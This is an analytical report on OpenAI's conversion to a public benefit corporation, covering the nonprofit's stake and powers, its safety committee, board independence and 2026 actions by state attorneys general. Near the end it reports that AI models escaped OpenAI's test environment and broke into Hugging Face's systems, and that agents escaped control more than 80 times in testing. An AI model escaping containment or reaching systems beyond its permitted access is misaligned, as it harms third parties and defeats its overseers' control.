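On the archive's home page, the two watchdogs write that OpenAI was becoming a PBC "without a fiduciary duty to humanity". The expression comes from OpenAI's Charter, which states, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity."

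This is correct about the PBC. Under Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2018), a PBC's directors have no duty to any person because of that person's interest in the public benefit. They must take the mission into account, but members of the public cannot enforce that requirement.

The description leaves out the nonprofit. Its directors would still have had a duty to the mission, including when they chose the PBC's directors or voted on a sale. The watchdogs therefore overstate when they write that OpenAI was "trading its legal obligation to humanity" for unlimited returns. The obligation would have survived in the nonprofit but covered far fewer decisions. Not For Private Gain made a similar mistake in April when it warned of a company with "legal duties to prioritize shareholder returns". A PBC's directors must consider those returns but don't have to put them first.

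Johnston's description of the duty as a legal obligation to every reader is imprecise, because in most states only the attorney general can act when a charity's directors breach their duties, as Carlson and Calder (2021) explain in *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets*. Johnston's claim that each of us might lose "a slice of the future to which we were previously entitled" is less accurate, because no individual was entitled to a share. Profits above the caps would have gone to the nonprofit, whose directors would have decided how to spend them.

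### What the archive asked for

In the press release for the archive, the Tech Oversight Project called for OpenAI to keep the profit caps, put its mission first and set up "robust oversight mechanisms" to hold it to its past commitments. The archive's home page groups the proposals under responsible governance, ethical leadership and shared benefits.

Not For Private Gain had been more specific in May. It called for the PBC's certificate of incorporation to state that officers and directors owe their primary duty to the mission and the Charter, ahead of shareholders. It also called for OpenAI either to give the nonprofit at least the powers it had under the operating agreement, including the power to dismiss executives, or to create another form of enforcement as independent and strong as the attorneys general. Delaware lets a company define its directors' powers in its certificate as long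 as the terms do not conflict with state law. It was less clear how far a PBC could go in ranking interests that the law requires its directors to balance.

In April, the coalition had asked the attorneys general to protect the profit caps, but in its May letter it set the caps aside to focus on the mission's legal priority. It suggested that OpenAI could simplify its capital structure and still protect that priority. The archive's publishers continued to ask for both the caps and the mission's legal priority.

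Keeping the caps was the harder request to grant, because SoftBank's last $20 billion depended on a change to investors' payouts. OpenAI could apparently have put the mission first in the certificate and still collected that money. Key investors seemed willing to accept the May plan, but it is unknown whether they would have accepted a PBC that ranked the mission above their returns.

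## The October 2025 agreement and what followed

The Midas Project followed the archive with an open letter to OpenAI in August 2025. Not For Private Gain later cited the letter when it complained that OpenAI had not told the public enough to judge the company's decisions. OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the two attorneys general.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed, on conditions, not to object to OpenAI's restructuring. California signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Delaware issued a statement of no objection. Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions in these agreements. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta said the concessions would ensure that OpenAI used charitable assets for their intended purpose and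 prioritized safety.

### Shares and votes

The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and OpenAI Group PBC replaced the capped-profit company. According to OpenAI's structure page, the nonprofit held 26% at closing, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. OpenAI valued the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion, which implies $500 billion for the whole company. All shareholders hold ordinary stock with no cap on returns.

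The nonprofit also received a warrant, a contractual right to more shares later. It will get those shares only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number depends on how far the price exceeds that level. A tenfold rise from the October valuation would make the company worth about $5 trillion, assuming it issued no new shares. OpenAI described the extra equity as "significant" but gave no number.

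The nonprofit controls the PBC through a separate class of shares called Class N stock. These shares give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, as well as the power to remove them and approve major decisions, much as OpenAI's lawyers had described in May 2025. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, an opinion piece with Orson Aguilar, Bracy (2026) points out that the nonprofit could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the board.

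However, other shareholders can also remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain, this takes a two-thirds vote, and they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The lawyers had not mentioned this power, and investors had nothing like it under the 2019 structure. The power would be hard to use at present. If each ordinary share carries one vote and the nonprofit opposes the removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. The nonprofit would lose this protection if it sold its stake, so its ordinary shares matter more for control than Bracy's point suggests.

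### Safety decisions

The most important concession is that the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. On all other issues, they balance the two, as directors of any PBC do.

The nonprofit also kept its Safety and Security Committee, which reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The May plan had left in doubt whether the nonprofit would keep the power to halt releases. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board and attends PBC board meetings as a non-voting observer.

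The limits of this power are unclear. The restructuring agreements define safety and security issues to include all the committee's actions and decisions, but this does not establish what the committee may decide. An unpublished board document from September 2024 apparently describes its powers more fully. Not For Private Gain regretted that the mission-only rule did not explicitly cover other decisions where commercial interests might conflict with the mission, such as lobbying.

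The table compares the archive's main warnings about the restructuring with these terms.

| Warning | Terms of October 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns would have no limit | Ordinary shares without caps | Came true |
| The mission would no longer come before profit | The mission comes first only on safety and security | Came true in part |
| The nonprofit's board would lose authority over the company | It appoints directors and can halt releases, but no longer manages the business | Came true in part |
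| Investors would gain influence | They can remove some directors by a two-thirds vote | Came true in part |

The nonprofit also lost its special right to govern AGI, and OpenAI no longer excludes AGI from the technology that Microsoft may use. OpenAI kept the Charter, which includes a promise to stop competing. Not For Private Gain argued that this promise would legally bind the PBC only if OpenAI put it in the certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI has not done.

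The attorneys general now supervise a narrower set of decisions, but they have more regular contact with the company. Senior PBC executives must be available to meet them at least quarterly, and a committee of nonprofit directors must be available twice a year. The nonprofit must give them 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a change to the PBC's mission.

### What the nonprofit gained and lost in money

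In a simple model, whether the nonprofit gains from the exchange of capped-profit rights for shares depends on how much OpenAI pays out. Let C be the most that all the other holders could receive under their caps, and let P be everything OpenAI ever pays out. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received P − C once P exceeded C. Under the new terms, it receives 0.26P. These are equal when P = C ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35C. Above that level, the nonprofit receives less than it would have under the old terms.

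The table assumes that C is $300 billion, so the break-even point is about $405 billion. These figures are illustrative, though C is close to the $275 billion of capped claims under the 2023 terms.

| Total paid out | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $350 billion | $50 billion | $91 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $390 billion |

The model leaves out several things:

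- **Order of payment.** The nonprofit is last in line here, but it also had a small capped claim of its own, which could have paid out earlier.
- **Timing.** Money now is worth more than the same sum in twenty years. The old caps were also due to rise by 20% a year, at least for Microsoft. If all of them rose at that rate and OpenAI paid nothing out, the break-even point would pass $1 trillion after five increases.
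- **Dilution.** The nonprofit's 26% will shrink if the PBC issues new shares to others. But new investors under the old structure would have added their own claims to C.
- **The warrant.** It would give the nonprofit more if OpenAI did extraordinarily well. It pays nothing if the company does well enough to pass the break-even point but its share price rises less than tenfold.

Not For Private Gain said the nonprofit's shares and warrant should have as much expected value as its old stake plus its right to profits above the caps, based on the projections OpenAI gave investors. The coalition doubted that they did, but it could not do the calculation because OpenAI had not disclosed the current caps or the full terms of the warrant.

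Expected value matters because a small chance of enormous profits can outweigh all the other outcomes. Suppose OpenAI has a 1% chance of paying out $10 trillion and otherwise pays out $200 billion. If C is $300 billion, the nonprofit's expected payout is $97 billion under the old terms and about $77 billion with the 26% stake. Under the old terms, however, there is a 99% chance that the nonprofit would get nothing above the caps.

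A charity could reasonably prefer the shares because they have value long before OpenAI pays out hundreds of billions, and the nonprofit can sell some of them to fund its work. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes The New York Times' report of 1 December 2026 on the nonprofit's new tax filing. The nonprofit entered 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with assets of about $167 billion, more than any other American charity. Of this, $140.2 billion was equity in the PBC and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares. According to the newspaper, the total had almost certainly risen since.

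This wealth is still mostly on paper, and its value could fall with OpenAI's. The nonprofit has also spent little of it. It awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025. Over the eight months to December 2026 it approved $1 billion in commitments and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same news. The commitments come to about 0.6% of the assets in the tax filing. The law requires private foundations to distribute about 5% a year. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, so the rule does not apply to it, but by comparison it has so far made little use of having the money early.

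Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant rewards rapid growth over 15 years, which could also bias the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee towards releasing models sooner. The nonprofit's old right to profits above the caps also gave it a financial interest in OpenAI's success, but without a 15-year deadline.

### The first year of nonprofit control

The nonprofit and the PBC share most of their directors. When the restructuring closed, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. The two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, serve on both boards.

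OpenAI had agreed that, within a year, a second director would serve only on the nonprofit's board. It met this commitment about six weeks early, on 9 September 2026, by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, says this was the bare minimum, since nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. Christiano's appointment adds expertise that Not For Private Gain had asked for. But two directors cannot outvote nine, so the nonprofit can act against the PBC's wishes only if some of the nine put their duty to the nonprofit first.

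The critics also question how independent those directors are. OpenAI promised a PBC board with an independent majority, but the board decides who counts as independent. Altman is the only director who works for the company. Not For Private Gain (2026) wrote in its September review that Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the agreement, when Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, personally held equity in Cerebras. These ties make it harder to rely on the description of directors as "independent", though they do not prove that any director acted improperly.

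The best evidence that the nonprofit uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said the Safety and Security Committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had caused delays many other times by asking for more information before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back.

The committee therefore has some influence over releases, but it is hard to tell how much because OpenAI has not published when the delays happened, how long they lasted or what the committee was worried about. A company gives up little by agreeing to a short delay, and Kolter did not describe a case where the committee insisted on a delay that executives opposed.

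Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave testimony that worried Not For Private Gain. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor answered that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The coalition thought this ignored the nonprofit's duty to oversee the PBC. His answer is less striking in context, because the lawyer had asked about research staff and the committee's members are directors, not researchers. But the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to support the committee, whose members all work part-time. As of September 2026, the nonprofit had no chief executive either.

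In the same review, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI on 20 commitments:

| Rating | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Compliance uncertain | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| To be determined | 2 |

The coalition recorded no definite breaches and three potential ones, which concerned the mission-only rule, the resources the PBC gives the nonprofit, and the independence of the PBC's directors. It presumed compliance in eight cases largely because it saw no sign of a breach, which is weak evidence when most of the relevant documents are private. Christiano's appointment has since settled one of the two commitments the coalition left open.

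The other is the PBC's annual public report on its progress towards the mission. OpenAI had not published the first one by September 2026, though it was not yet overdue. The coalition asked OpenAI to explain in it which decisions count as safety decisions, when the committee had delayed releases and what staff the committee had. OpenAI could answer most of the open questions about the first year in the report, but the agreements require only that it show progress towards the mission.

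### The planned share listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). In September, Not For Private Gain cited reports that the listing would happen in 2027 or sooner. Bracy and Aguilar write that the company could be worth as much as $1 trillion and that no charity of this kind has ever taken public a business it controls.

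A listing would not by itself remove the nonprofit's Class N stock, and the PBC could not weaken that stock's rights without the nonprofit's approval. But nine of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they would be on both sides of that decision. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's power over directors and the committee's contractual rights would survive the listing. Aguilar and Bracy belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 organizations, which asked the federal securities regulator to make OpenAI tell investors about the risks of its unusual governance.

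A listing could strengthen enforcement of the mission in one way. At a valuation of $1 trillion, shareholders would need a 2% stake, worth $20 billion, to sue the directors of an unlisted PBC, but only $2 million in shares to sue those of a listed one. Many more investors could therefore sue after a listing, though most would probably care more about returns than about the mission.

### California and Delaware in 2026

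EyesOnOpenAI had already asked Bonta in May 2026 to revisit his agreement with OpenAI in light of evidence from the Musk trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Both states took formal action only after a serious safety failure. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models had escaped its test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

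The incident tested the new safety rules, because OpenAI's staff had to decide how to test and supervise the models. OpenAI said the Safety and Security Committee would oversee the investigation. It is not publicly known whether the committee had heard about earlier warning signs or took part in the decisions that led to the incident. Not For Private Gain cited the incident when it rated OpenAI potentially noncompliant with the mission-only rule. That rating goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the rule concerns what directors may consider, and a company can test its models badly even if no director put stockholders' financial interests first.

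Bonta, the California Attorney General, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its safety practices and obstructed his investigation. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

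An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The spokesperson added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and would continue to work with Bonta's office.

Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not for breach of the October 2025 agreement, so he could win without showing that OpenAI had broken any of the agreement's terms. He alleges that OpenAI's culture puts growth ahead of safety, which is close to the concern behind the mission-only rule, but proving a breach of that rule would require evidence about what the directors considered.

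The case still matters for the nonprofit, because Bonta named it as a defendant alongside the PBC. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, so the order to change practices and give up profits would probably affect OpenAI far more.

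Delaware has gone less far. Its Department of Justice served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not an allegation that OpenAI broke its agreement with the state. The investigation could still give Delaware's attorney general a first detailed view of how the nonprofit's board handled a serious safety failure.
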